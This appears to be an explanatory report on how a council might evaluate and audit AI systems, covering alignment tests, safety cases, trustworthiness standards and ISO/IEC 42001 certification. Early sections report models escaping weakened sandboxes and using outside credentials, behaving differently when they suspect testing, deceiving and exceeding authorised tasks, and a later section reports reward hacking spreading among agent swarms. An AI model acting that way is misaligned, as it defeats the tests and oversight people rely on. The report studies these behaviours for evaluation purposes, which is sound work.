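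They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasoned that it was in a simulation. That seems right for the council too, because an agent that can convince itself that a real software maintainer is simulated might do the same with a claimant.

Newer models behaved better in the exercise, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being tested, and the failure rate can't show which, because either would lower it. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes a report for which the institute interviewed 25 experts, who disagreed about whether scenarios built to bring out misbehaviour provide any meaningful evidence.

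### Tests that developers act on

Developers rely on such scenarios anyway. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes one that Anthropic now runs before it releases a model. The model gets a routine task inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach. The testers deliberately weaken the sandbox and leave something outside it that would help with the task.

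Recent Claude models reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of these scenarios, but they go on to misbehave much less often than earlier models. The release figures for Mythos 5.2, which probably come from the same test, show that the failure rate depends heavily on what the evaluator counts as a failure. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

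The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% means very little, because Anthropic would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to distinguish the two rates reliably. The fall from 39% is far too large to be due to chance, and it is good news if the models behave the same way outside the test. However, suspicions of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic concedes that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

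O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found that simple measures in deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, made models reach outside the sandbox up to 96% less often. Some of the apparent misalignment therefore came from unclear instructions, and a buyer can reduce it without retraining the model. The finding also means that a score for the model alone won't match the score for the system in which the council installs it.

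Alignment tests have stopped at least one release. On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is a good example of the SQuaRE method, because OpenAI set a standard, measured its product against it and accepted the result even though that meant giving up a planned release. xAI, by contrast, released a coding model that had exceeded xAI's own limit on dishonest answers.

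A failed alignment test is usually stronger evidence than a passed one. A model that recognises a test may behave better, so if it fails anyway, the developer has good reason to worry. A pass could mean that the model is well aligned or that it recognised the test. A pass is also weaker evidence if the developer has tried several versions. Suppose a badly aligned version has a 20% chance of passing. If a developer tests five such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and there is no evidence that it passed by luck. But a buyer should ask how many versions failed before the one on sale, as the council did with its fraud detector.

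### Arguing for one use: the safety case

The main alternative to a score is a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. Engineers first identify hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable. They then break a claim about the whole system into smaller claims, give evidence for each, and explain why the evidence supports it.

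The council's main claim might be that, for the next six months, the agent can close benefit claims without leaving anybody unable to pay the rent. The case could rest on these smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent can't stop payments that have already started | A test of its permissions on the council's own system |
| Clerks review every closure within five days | Records from a two-month trial |
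| The council can pay a wrongly closed claim before the rent is due | Payment times for the past year |
| Wrongful closures are few enough for the clerks to handle | The 3,000 trials |

Only the last claim depends on the agent's alignment, and it could still hold even if the estimated failure rate is far too low. If the true rate is 2.5% instead of 0.1%, the clerks will face 250 wrongful closures a month instead of ten. The council can check in advance whether the clerks could cope with that. A rating of "alignment: 99.9%" would not have shown that this check was needed.

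AI developers have begun to make similar arguments about much more general models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". By September 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

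Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains the argument behind the new estimate. One of its eight main claims is that severe misalignment pervading a model's behaviour unnoticed is "very unlikely". The four claims supporting this one are weaker, with two at "unlikely" and two at "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, how Anthropic trained the current models, and its tests of those models.

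Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose a reader starts with even odds of hidden misalignment, and each of the four pieces cuts those odds to a third. If the pieces are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1%. If all four rely on tests that models can recognise, together they are worth little more than one piece, and the probability is about 25%. These numbers are invented, and the real overlap is surely partial. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

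METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

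Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. METR has also been willing to reject Anthropic's arguments. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported an earlier report's conclusion about the risk from models automating research. The safety case is better than a score of 3.1% in this respect, because it gives a reviewer much more to disagree with.

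Its weaknesses come mostly from who writes it and when. The developer chooses the claims, and a team that wants to release a model will look harder for supporting evidence than for claims it has missed. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", where the document only rubber-stamps a decision. Feakins and colleagues think current work on AI risks this. They criticise one published example for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument to connect the two.

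They also object that AI developers mostly write the case after they have built the model, and base it on tests that found nothing wrong. In aviation, an engine is safe to use because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and the tests are only one part of the argument. The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers, who can't yet say which choices in training produce an aligned model. But that gap in knowledge is a reason to be cautious about the conclusion. Anthropic's supporting claim about its training processes is one of the two that Anthropic rates only "somewhat unlikely".

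An argument that depends on a model's limited capabilities also goes out of date. METR's best guess applied to the models Anthropic had in summer 2026, and a more capable model would need different support. Capability gains affect the council's case less because it depends mostly on permissions, clerks and payment dates. But if the supplier's update lets the agent stop payments, the first row of the table is no longer true, and the council has to make the argument again before installing the update.

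## Combining separate ratings into one judgement of trustworthiness

A safety case ends in one claim that the council can accept or reject. For the fraud detector, the council has separate results for correctness, robustness, transparency and fairness, but councillors want to know whether the detector is trustworthy. ISO/IEC defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the joint committee for information technology standards, an advisory group proposed this definition after meetings in 2018 and 2019.

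The definition does not specify which expectations count. ISO/IEC counts as stakeholders anyone affected by a decision, or who believes they are. Investigators expect the detector to find fraud, claimants expect it not to flag honest people, and taxpayers expect it to save money. To make the definition usable, standards bodies attach lists of characteristics to it.

### Six lists

ISO/IEC TR 24028, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), lists 12 characteristics of trustworthiness as examples. ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary titled *Trustworthiness* (2022), keeps all 12 and adds accuracy, controllability and robustness. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, lists seven requirements. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US National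 Institute of Standards and Technology, lists seven characteristics.

The draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059, CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), is a quality model, but it covers many of the same topics. The newest list is the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a series of draft standards that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing at the European Commission's request.

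The table goes by the names in each list, so a dash doesn't mean that the document ignores the subject.

| Attribute | TR 24028 | TS 5723 | EU expert group | NIST | Draft 25059 | European framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Part 2 |
| Accountability | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Safety | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Privacy | yes | yes | yes | yes | in a note | – |
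| Security | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | – |
| Reliability | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | – |
| Robustness | – | yes | yes | – | yes | Part 5 |
| Human control | – | controllability | human agency and oversight | – | user controllability, intervenability | Part 3 |
| Accuracy | – | yes | – | validity | functional correctness | Part 4 |
| Fairness | – | – | yes | yes | in a note | – |
| Resilience | yes | yes | – | yes | – | – |
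| Usability | yes | yes | – | – | interaction capability | – |
| Authenticity, availability, integrity | yes | yes | – | – | yes | – |
| Explainability | – | – | – | yes | in a note | – |
| Environment | – | – | yes | – | yes | – |
| Quality | yes | yes | – | – | the whole model | – |
| Logging | – | – | – | – | – | Part 1 |

Only transparency appears in all six lists. Logging appears in one, although most organisations would show that they are accountable by keeping records. Fairness is missing from both general ISO/IEC lists. The main text of TR 24028 does mention it, in a passage on machine learning, where trustworthiness "also implies fairness of the system's behaviour". A council that used only the list would not have tested for fairness.

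The European framework is short partly because its committees cover other subjects in separate documents. ILNAS's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists European drafts on bias, cybersecurity and risk management. A supplier's detector could therefore meet all five parts of the trustworthiness framework and still treat one group of claimants badly.

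The framework is also unfinished. An older version, listed by Serbia's standards institute (ISS), covered logging, transparency and human oversight in a single part. Human oversight now has its own part, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which was open for public consultation in Germany until 7 October.

The row for quality is circular, because TR 24028 and TS 5723 treat quality as one characteristic of trustworthiness, while CEN describes trustworthiness partly as a set of requirements within the quality models. The standards therefore don't settle whether the council should include its quality score in its trustworthiness score or the other way round.

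### One word, two meanings

Even where the lists share a word, its meaning may differ. In TS 5723, accountability for a system means that people can trace every action to whoever or whatever performed it, while for an organisation it means an obligation to answer for what it does. The fraud detector would be accountable only in the first sense if it kept a perfect record of which version flagged which claim, but no one at the council had the job of answering a claimant who complained.

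The definitions of integrity are even less consistent. TS 5723 defines it both as the absence of unauthorized changes to data and as accuracy and completeness. TR 24028 adds a third meaning, an AI system's respect for "sound moral and ethical principles". A supplier that reports high integrity may therefore mean that its data is protected from tampering or that its system follows ethical principles.

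Five of the 15 characteristics in TS 5723 have two definitions each: integrity, quality, reliability, resilience and transparency. ISO/IEC kept both because different fields use the words differently. That is sensible for a dictionary, but anyone who adds up ratings has to know which definition each rating is based on. ISO/IEC JTC 1 reports that its working group on trustworthiness decided in 2026 to set up a subgroup on vocabulary gaps between the group's projects.

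### A set of attributes, or something more

TR 24028 describes trustworthiness both as a requirement "specifying emergent properties of a system" and as an ongoing organisational process. An emergent property belongs to the whole system and can't be found in any one part, just as a traffic jam can't be found in any one car. But the sentence that calls these properties emergent also explains them as "a set of characteristics with their attributes", which treats an emergent property as equivalent to a list.

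The council would do different work under each view of trustworthiness. If trustworthiness is a set of attributes, an evaluator only needs to rate each one. If it is emergent, the evaluator must also test the detector together with the council's clerks, payment system and appeals office. If it is a process, somebody has to keep checking the supplier. If the supplier stops monitoring the detector in June, the detector is less trustworthy by July, even though the model hasn't changed. The draft of ISO/IEC 25059 names the management system standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a guide to this process.

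Lewis and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping trustworthiness from their list because it is a composite of other attributes. That was right for a list of things to test on a component, but a buyer still has to work out how to combine those attributes into one judgement.

### Three rules, two verdicts

ISO/IEC offers no formula for combining the ratings, because TR 24028 puts "levels of trustworthiness" outside its scope. Suppose the council's evaluator converts the fraud detector's results to a scale from 0 to 1. Correctness, robustness and transparency each get 0.95, and fairness gets 0.30. The council's threshold is 0.75.

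| Rule | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average: (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.30) / 4 | 0.79 | Pass |
| Geometric mean: fourth root of the four ratings multiplied together | 0.71 | Fail |
| Minimum: the lowest rating | 0.30 | Fail |

The detector passes when its ratings are averaged because its strengths offset an unrelated weakness. Good documentation doesn't help a family wrongly investigated for fraud. Averaging also gives the supplier a poor incentive. Raising either transparency or fairness by 0.05 adds the same amount to the score, and writing ten more pages of documentation is usually cheaper than retraining a model.

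Weighting the attributes doesn't remove the problem. If fairness has weight w and the other three share the rest equally, the score is 0.95 − 0.65w, which falls below 0.75 only when w is more than about 0.31. The detector would therefore fail only if the council gave fairness over a third more weight than robustness. Even if fairness had twice the weight of each other attribute (w = 0.4), the detector would pass with a fairness rating of 0.46. A geometric mean is stricter about low ratings, but with equal weights the detector would still pass with a fairness rating of 0.37.

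The minimum rule is also flawed, because it becomes harsher as the list of attributes gets longer. Suppose the detector is good enough on all 12 attributes, but has a 5% chance of failing each test through sampling error. If the errors are independent, it has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of failing at least one test, so a supplier would have reason to argue for a short list.

The result under each of the three rules also depends on how the evaluator turned measurements into ratings. In the original test, the detector wrongly flagged 198 of 9,900 honest claims. Suppose 108 of these came from the 7,920 honest claims made by the majority and 90 from the 1,980 made by a minority group. The false alarm rates are then 1.36% and 4.55%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a fairness rating of 0.30, while subtracting their difference from 1 gives 0.97. Both calculations are common and correct,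 but with the second the detector passes under every rule in the table.

The ratio of the rates seems a better choice here than the difference, because when most claims are honest and few get flagged, the difference is small even if one group is more than three times as likely to be wrongly accused. The difference might be more informative for an attribute where errors are common. The evaluator has to make a choice like this for every attribute, and readers can't see those choices in a combined score of 0.79.

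### Floors, profiles and who decides

A more defensible method is to set a minimum rating for each attribute that matters, reject any system that falls below one, and allow tradeoffs only above the minimums. NIST comes close to this position. It regards an accurate but opaque system as undesirable, and also a secure but unfair one, which implies that no amount of security makes up for unfairness. It also calls for "balancing tradeoffs" between characteristics, which makes sense once every characteristic is at least tolerable.

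The EU guidelines have one explicit veto, which concerns human dignity. According to *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a summary by the think tank cep, the guidelines accept that ethical principles can conflict. Facial recognition, for example, may reduce crime but also limit privacy. The expert group wanted people to resolve such conflicts through "reasoned reflection", but it did not allow anyone to weigh human dignity against other rights. The principle is clear but hard to use as a test, because nobody has a measure of dignity with a passing value. The council could turn part of it into a checkable rule, such as requiring that a person read the claim before the detector can stop a payment.

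The harms identified in a risk assessment are a good basis for setting floors. TR 24028 recommends risk management partly because it works where no recognised quality measures exist. If a wrongful investigation typically delays a family's rent by three weeks, the council can decide how many such delays it is prepared to cause, and for whom. A floor based on that decision is easier to defend than an unexplained figure such as 0.75.

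The council could also publish a profile instead of a total, with each rating beside its floor and the evidence for it. A profile works well when one product is at least as good as its rival on every attribute, but this becomes rarer as the list grows. If two detectors are equally likely to be better on each attribute, independently of the others, one of them will be better on all of four attributes 12.5% of the time, and on all of 12 only about once in 2,000 comparisons. In most real purchases, then, somebody has to decide which attributes matter more.

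The result can depend on who chooses the weights. Suppose one detector scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.7 for fairness, and another scores 0.8 and 0.9. If these are the only two attributes, the first has the higher weighted average when correctness gets more than two-thirds of the weight. The fraud team might reasonably give correctness 70%, and a tenants' association might reasonably give it 50%, so the two groups would rank the detectors differently.

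NIST wants a "broad set of interested parties" to inform such decisions, but consultation doesn't determine who makes the final decision. For a council, it should probably be the elected councillors, because they answer to both claimants and taxpayers. They should hear from claimants and set the minimum ratings and weights before seeing any supplier's results. The supplier shouldn't choose the weights, because a supplier that has seen its scores can nearly always find reasonable-looking weights under which it wins.

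### What the trade-offs cost

The council may not be able to meet every minimum by asking for a better detector, because improving one attribute can make another worse. Suppose the supplier makes its detector less likely to flag claims from the minority group, until the groups' false alarm rates match. False alarms in the minority group drop from 90 to 27. If the detector also catches 12 of that group's 20 frauds instead of 16, overall recall falls from 80% to 76%.

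Accuracy, however, rises from 97.8% to 98.4%, because the detector raises 63 fewer false alarms and misses only four more frauds. Whether making the detector fairer has made it less correct depends on which measures of correctness and fairness the council uses. The detector now catches 80% of frauds in the majority and 60% in the minority, so an evaluator who requires both error rates to match between the groups would still fail it.

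In practice, a model can be made fairer with very little loss of accuracy. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani measured this trade-off in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2021), using programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. They adjusted the models' scores after training and made the results much fairer without losing accuracy. The finding is encouraging because these programmes had limited places to allocate, much as the council has limited investigators, but it does not guarantee the same result for a detector that nobody has tested in this way.

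The loss of accuracy from protecting privacy is more predictable. Under differential privacy, a formal standard of protection, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. For a simple count, a standard method adds random noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 cases when ε = 0.1. The council could publish a citywide total of 2,000 fraud cases this way with little loss of accuracy, but a figure of ten cases for one district would be useless.

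Developers can train whole models under the same guarantee, but performance suffers more. Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. That is a large loss for a general assistant, but it might be acceptable for a hospital whose patients' records could otherwise leak through the model's answers.

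Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models with most of their internal connections set to zero, so that people could trace how the models did simple tasks. They report in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) that models with fewer connections were easier to understand but less capable. Larger models had a better trade-off, although the method was hard to extend beyond tens of millions of active connections. The amount of capability lost for explainability can therefore change, and a minimum explainability rating that no supplier can meet this year may be reasonable in two years.

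### Agents that pass alone and fail together

Every rule so far assumes that ratings of the parts are enough to judge the whole. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) is strong evidence against this for AI agents. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

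Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, and the agents carried the habit over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Suppose the council uses ten agents to process benefit claims, and each cheats on 2% of tasks when tested alone. An evaluator who treats them as independent would expect 0.2 cheats each time all ten do a task, and an 18% chance of at least one. If the other nine see the first cheat succeed, and 94% of them copy it, the expected number rises to about 1.7. The calculation is crude because it assumes that every agent sees the cheat in time to copy it. But all ten agents would have the same good rating, so neither the average nor the minimum rating would reveal this risk.

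The evaluator has to test the team as the council will run it, with the same shared records and messages. A good rating for the team would no longer apply if the council added an eleventh agent from another supplier.

A system can also be better than its parts, for example when a clerk handles the unusual claims that the detector can't. A minimum rule applied to the parts would fail this system for a weakness that the clerk already covers.

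### What a list is still good for

The lists are still useful without a total score, because they prevent omissions. Several lists do this better than one. A council that started from TR 24028 would have had no heading for fairness, the attribute on which its detector did worst. Comparing TR 24028 with the EU or NIST list would have filled the gap in a few minutes.

Separate ratings also give people something specific to disagree about. Councillors who see only a combined score of 0.79 can approve the detector without discussing who gets wrongly flagged. If they see a profile of separate ratings, a councillor who wants to sign the contract has to argue that it is acceptable for honest claimants in one group to face more than three times the usual risk of an investigation. The others can then ask what the supplier would charge to reduce the 90 false alarms to 27.

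## What auditors check and which standards they use

Councillors who argue about the 90 false alarms are assuming that someone counted them correctly. A council without its own evaluator has to rely on an auditor, an independent person who compares evidence with agreed criteria and reports any mismatch. Not every standard can supply those criteria. ISO/IEC 17007 advises committees on how to write documents that suit conformity assessment, and Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), lists it among the references for assessments under European law.

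An auditor needs mandatory requirements, worded with "shall", because recommendations don't have to be met. The requirements must apply to a defined object, such as one version of a payroll system or one company's testing department. The auditor and the company must know what counts as evidence. The auditor must also be competent, and preferably another body checks that competence.

| Standard | Requirements that somebody can fail | Object | Usual evidence | Who can audit it |
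|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25010 | No passing values for a product | Software product | Measurements | Laboratories, for a few characteristics |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | No passing values for a product | AI system | Measurements, few of them agreed | No established scheme |
| ISO/IEC 5259-3 | Yes | How an organisation manages data quality | Plans and records | Auditors who know data management |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | Yes, but only "should" is new in seven processes | Life cycle processes | Records of each process | Auditors who know software processes |
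| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | An organisation's AI management system | Documents, records, interviews | Accredited certification bodies |

The only standards an auditor can't use as they stand are the two that describe the product, because they leave the buyer and supplier to set the passing values.

### A certification audit, step by step

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI, together called an AI management system. An annex lists controls, such as one on data quality. The organisation records which controls it applies, and why, in a "statement of applicability".

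If the supplier of the council's fraud detector wants a certificate, two standards govern the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to management systems of every kind, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI. India's accreditation board, NABCB, sets out the clauses of both in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for assessing certification bodies.

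The supplier first proposes a scope, for example the development of fraud models at its Leeds office. The certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks. If a contractor in another city labels the claims, the supplier must include that contractor in its risk assessment.

The body then works out how long the audit will take. NSAI, Ireland's standards body, starts from the number of employees involved in the AI life cycle and adjusts the time by percentages for regulated sectors, complex systems, sensitive uses and third-party work. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, a yearly follow-up audit takes about two to five days or more, a third as long as the initial audit. The initial audit would therefore take roughly six to 15 days.

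In stage 1, the auditors read the supplier's documents, including its AI policy, risk assessment and statement of applicability. They check the design of the management system and whether the supplier is ready for the rest of the audit. Serious gaps can postpone or cancel stage 2.

In stage 2, the auditors check whether the supplier does what it promises in its documents. The rules list interviews, observation and the review of records as methods, and allow others. Suppose the supplier's procedure requires a second investigator to check a sample of the labels before each release. The head of data tells the auditors that this always happens, but when they ask for the records of ten releases, they find that three have none.

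When a supplier doesn't meet a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity, which must cite the requirement and the evidence. They are not allowed to suggest the cause or a remedy. This can frustrate a supplier that is paying experts to visit, but an auditor who recommended a remedy would be judging their own advice a year later.

The supplier works out the cause of each nonconformity and proposes a correction. For a minor nonconformity, the certification body only has to accept the plan. For a major one, which casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose, the body has to verify that the correction worked. If it can't do so within six months of stage 2 of the audit, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending a certificate.

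Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate, which lasts three years. A surveillance audit follows within 12 months and another in the second year. These needn't cover the whole system, but they must include complaints, changes and progress on earlier nonconformities. The certification body can also audit at short notice, for example to investigate a complaint.

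### What a sample can miss

The auditors caught the missing label checks because the lapses were common. Rarer lapses are easy to miss. If the supplier skipped a required test for ten of its 200 model changes, a random sample of ten change records has a 41% chance of including at least one of those ten. The auditors would have to read about 50 records to raise that chance to 95%.

The rules require auditors to tell the client at the closing meeting that their evidence came from a sample and is therefore uncertain, and to repeat this warning in the written report. Most buyers see the certificate rather than the report, and the rules for the certificate's contents don't require the warning.

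Auditors may also learn late about changes made between audits. The supplier must tell the certification body without delay about changes that may affect its management system. The standard's examples, as given by NABCB, include new ownership, new key staff, new sites and major changes to processes, but not retraining a model. If the supplier replaced the council's detector a week after the audit, the auditors might not see the records for nearly a year.

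### ISO/IEC 42006 and the people who audit

Anyone can issue a certificate, so accreditation bodies such as NABCB check certifiers against a set of general rules. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which supplements those rules for AI (ISO, 2025).

Much of it concerns independence. A certification body may not advise its 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits under another name or outsource the certification audit. But the client still pays the certifier and can choose a different one next time.

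A certifier in that position may be tempted to win business by offering a shorter audit. This is probably why 14 of the standard's 31 pages, according to the contents list in ISO (2025), are about calculating audit time. The annex with the calculation is mandatory, and the certifier may divide the time among its team but not reduce the total.

Auditors need at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of audit training. They also need recent experience of auditing management systems. A person can meet these conditions without having trained a model. The team as a whole must understand machine learning methods, but it might still have trouble noticing that the same claimants appear in the training and test data.

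Auditing experience is still scarce in what BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) calls "a new certification market". A team leader normally needs to have taken part in three 42001 audits, but three information security audits are enough during a transition period of up to two years.

Every member of an audit team must know the terminology of ISO/IEC 22989 and the life cycle processes of ISO/IEC 5338. The team as a whole must also know about data quality, with ISO/IEC 5259-3 as the reference, and about risk management, impact assessment and bias. The list of required standards doesn't include ISO/IEC 25010 or 25059.

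Before the audit, the certifier also has to ask whether the client will withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors need the withheld material, the audit can't take place until the client grants access. But the certifier decides what the auditors need, and a team that mainly reads procedures can complete an audit without seeing much of the code or data.

### What the council learns from a certificate

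A 42001 certificate must state that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". The supplier can't put the certification mark on its detector or imply that the detector is certified. The general rules also state that a management system audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

One example is AENOR's *Certificado del Sistema de Gestión de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), which the Spanish certification body issued to the technology company Izertis. Its scope covers the development and deployment of AI solutions based on machine learning, deep learning and large language models, at offices in Gijón and Madrid. The scope lists no model or version, and it refers to the statement of applicability for the controls. A customer would have to ask Izertis for that statement to find out which controls the company left out.

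The council would learn from such a certificate that its supplier has procedures and that outsiders saw a sample of them in use, but not whether the detector's recall is 80% or 40%. Stage 2 checks that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures", so a supplier that sets itself low targets can still pass, as it can under ISO/IEC 5259-3.

Auditors have some power to challenge a low target, because they must also check that the supplier has chosen the controls required by its risk assessment. If the supplier rated wrongful investigations as a serious harm in that assessment but accepts labels that are wrong 30% of the time, a good auditor can record the contradiction as a nonconformity. The certificate will look the same, however, if a timid auditor only notes that the target exists.

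### A product certificate from Spain

Auditors can certify the product itself, at least for conventional software. *Software Product Quality Evaluation and Certification Ecosystem* explains that the SQuaRE standards have no certification scheme of their own, so AENOR and a laboratory called AQCLab built one. AQCLab tests the software, then AENOR reviews the laboratory's report, audits the developer on site and decides whether to issue a certificate.

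In 2024 the University of Cádiz had its program EvalCOMIX-FLOASS_MD evaluated under the scheme for functional suitability, the characteristic that covers the payroll system's two wrong functions. The criteria come from AENOR's internal rules and from thresholds that the laboratory and AENOR set, because ISO/IEC 25010 has none. AQCLab takes individual measurements, combines them into a value for each sub-characteristic and then for the whole characteristic, and converts the final value into a level from 1 to 5.

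AENOR found that the program conformed, based on a laboratory report dated 4 June 2024 and its own audit report of 27 September. The certificate, AENOR (2024), took effect the same day as the audit report and expires on 27 September 2027. It is valid only together with the two reports, so a buyer who wants to know what the laboratory measured can at least ask for them by number.

This is much closer than a 42001 certificate to what the council wanted from its two consultants. It applies to one version, 4.4.4, and one characteristic. For maintainability, the university needed another laboratory report and another certificate, AENOR's *Certificado de Conformidad Calidad de Producto Software* (2024). Neither certificate covers security, which surely matters to a university that stores students' marks.

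AENOR's *ISO 25000* presents product certification as a way for buyers to choose between products. That works only if both products are certified for the same characteristic and were measured in the same way. The second condition is easy to meet while one laboratory does the testing. It would be harder with several, because AQCLab uses internal procedures based on the standards, and ENAC, Spain's accreditation body, warns that accrediting such a procedure does not imply that it is equivalent to the standard method.

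### Could the scheme certify the fraud detector?

AQCLab's accreditation in ENAC's *Anexo Técnico* (2023) covers tests of maintainability, functional suitability and data quality. The maintainability tests cover source code in Java, .NET, PHP, C++, JavaScript, Android, Groovy and Objective-C, but not Python, the language developers use for most machine learning software. Even if ENAC added Python, a test of the code would cover only the program that trains the detector, which excludes the millions of numbers the detector learned.

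Data quality tests check the databases of software applications against ISO/IEC 25012. They would find the missing rent in claim 3 but might not reveal that the training set contained too few claims from hostels, because ISO/IEC 25012 doesn't cover representativeness. Functional suitability tests would require counting functions, which is a problem when there is only one.

ISO/IEC TS 25058 is the obvious document for filling these gaps, and Trenta considers it the accepted reference for evaluating AI quality. But it offers guidance, not requirements, so an auditor can't record a nonconformity against it. A scheme would have to turn that guidance into requirements, as AENOR did for ISO/IEC 25010, by choosing the measures, thresholds and test data. A planned specification on verification and validation, ISO/IEC TS 17847, would add formal proofs and simulation to the testing.

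Trenta also says that a pass or fail is enough for certification, but a score is more helpful to industry and users. If the certificate for the council's detector reported only a "pass", it would omit recall, the figure the council most needs to plan its investigators' work.

A three-year certificate also depends on the product staying the same. Trenta notes that some manufacturers sell AI devices "frozen", so that buyers can count on the behaviour they tested. Freezing the fraud detector would keep it the same as the certified product, but it wouldn't have prevented the loss of precision when claims moved online. A product certificate for AI would need an expiry date and also an expiry condition, such as a change to the claim form, that triggers a retest.

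### Looking for audits against ISO/IEC 25059

A search of product certificates, accreditation documents, rules for certifiers and recent research on AI auditing found no published audit that used ISO/IEC 25059 as its criteria. The EvalCOMIX certificates refer to the SQuaRE series in general, and as far as they show, EvalCOMIX is not an AI system.

Some of these missing mentions are weak evidence that ISO/IEC 25059 isn't used. ENAC issued its 2023 list four months before the standard was published, so the list couldn't have included it. Certifiers must also keep clients' information confidential, and a company that had its model privately evaluated against 25059 would have no duty to disclose it.

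The absence of ISO/IEC 25059 from ISO/IEC 42006 is better evidence, since 42006 came out two years later and lists the documents its committee thought auditors should know. An auditor may still encounter 25059 indirectly. Trenta points out that ISO/IEC 42001 refers to it, so a supplier can take its performance targets from 25059's quality model, and the auditor will check whether the supplier met them. In that case, 25059 is part of the supplier's paperwork, and the requirement comes from 42001.

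### Assessment catalogues

Catalogues are meant to fill the gap between a list of attributes and a certificate. The *AI Assessment Catalog* from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. An assessor first decides how much protection each dimension needs in the application. The developer then sets targets for the risks that matter, documents how it addressed them, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

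For the fraud detector, fairness would need a lot of protection. The supplier might set a maximum ratio between the two groups' false alarm rates, report the measured ratio, and have to explain why claimants should accept it. This approach resembles a safety case for each dimension and makes the assessor look at results as well as procedures. It also needs an assessor who can judge an argument, and two good assessors may disagree.

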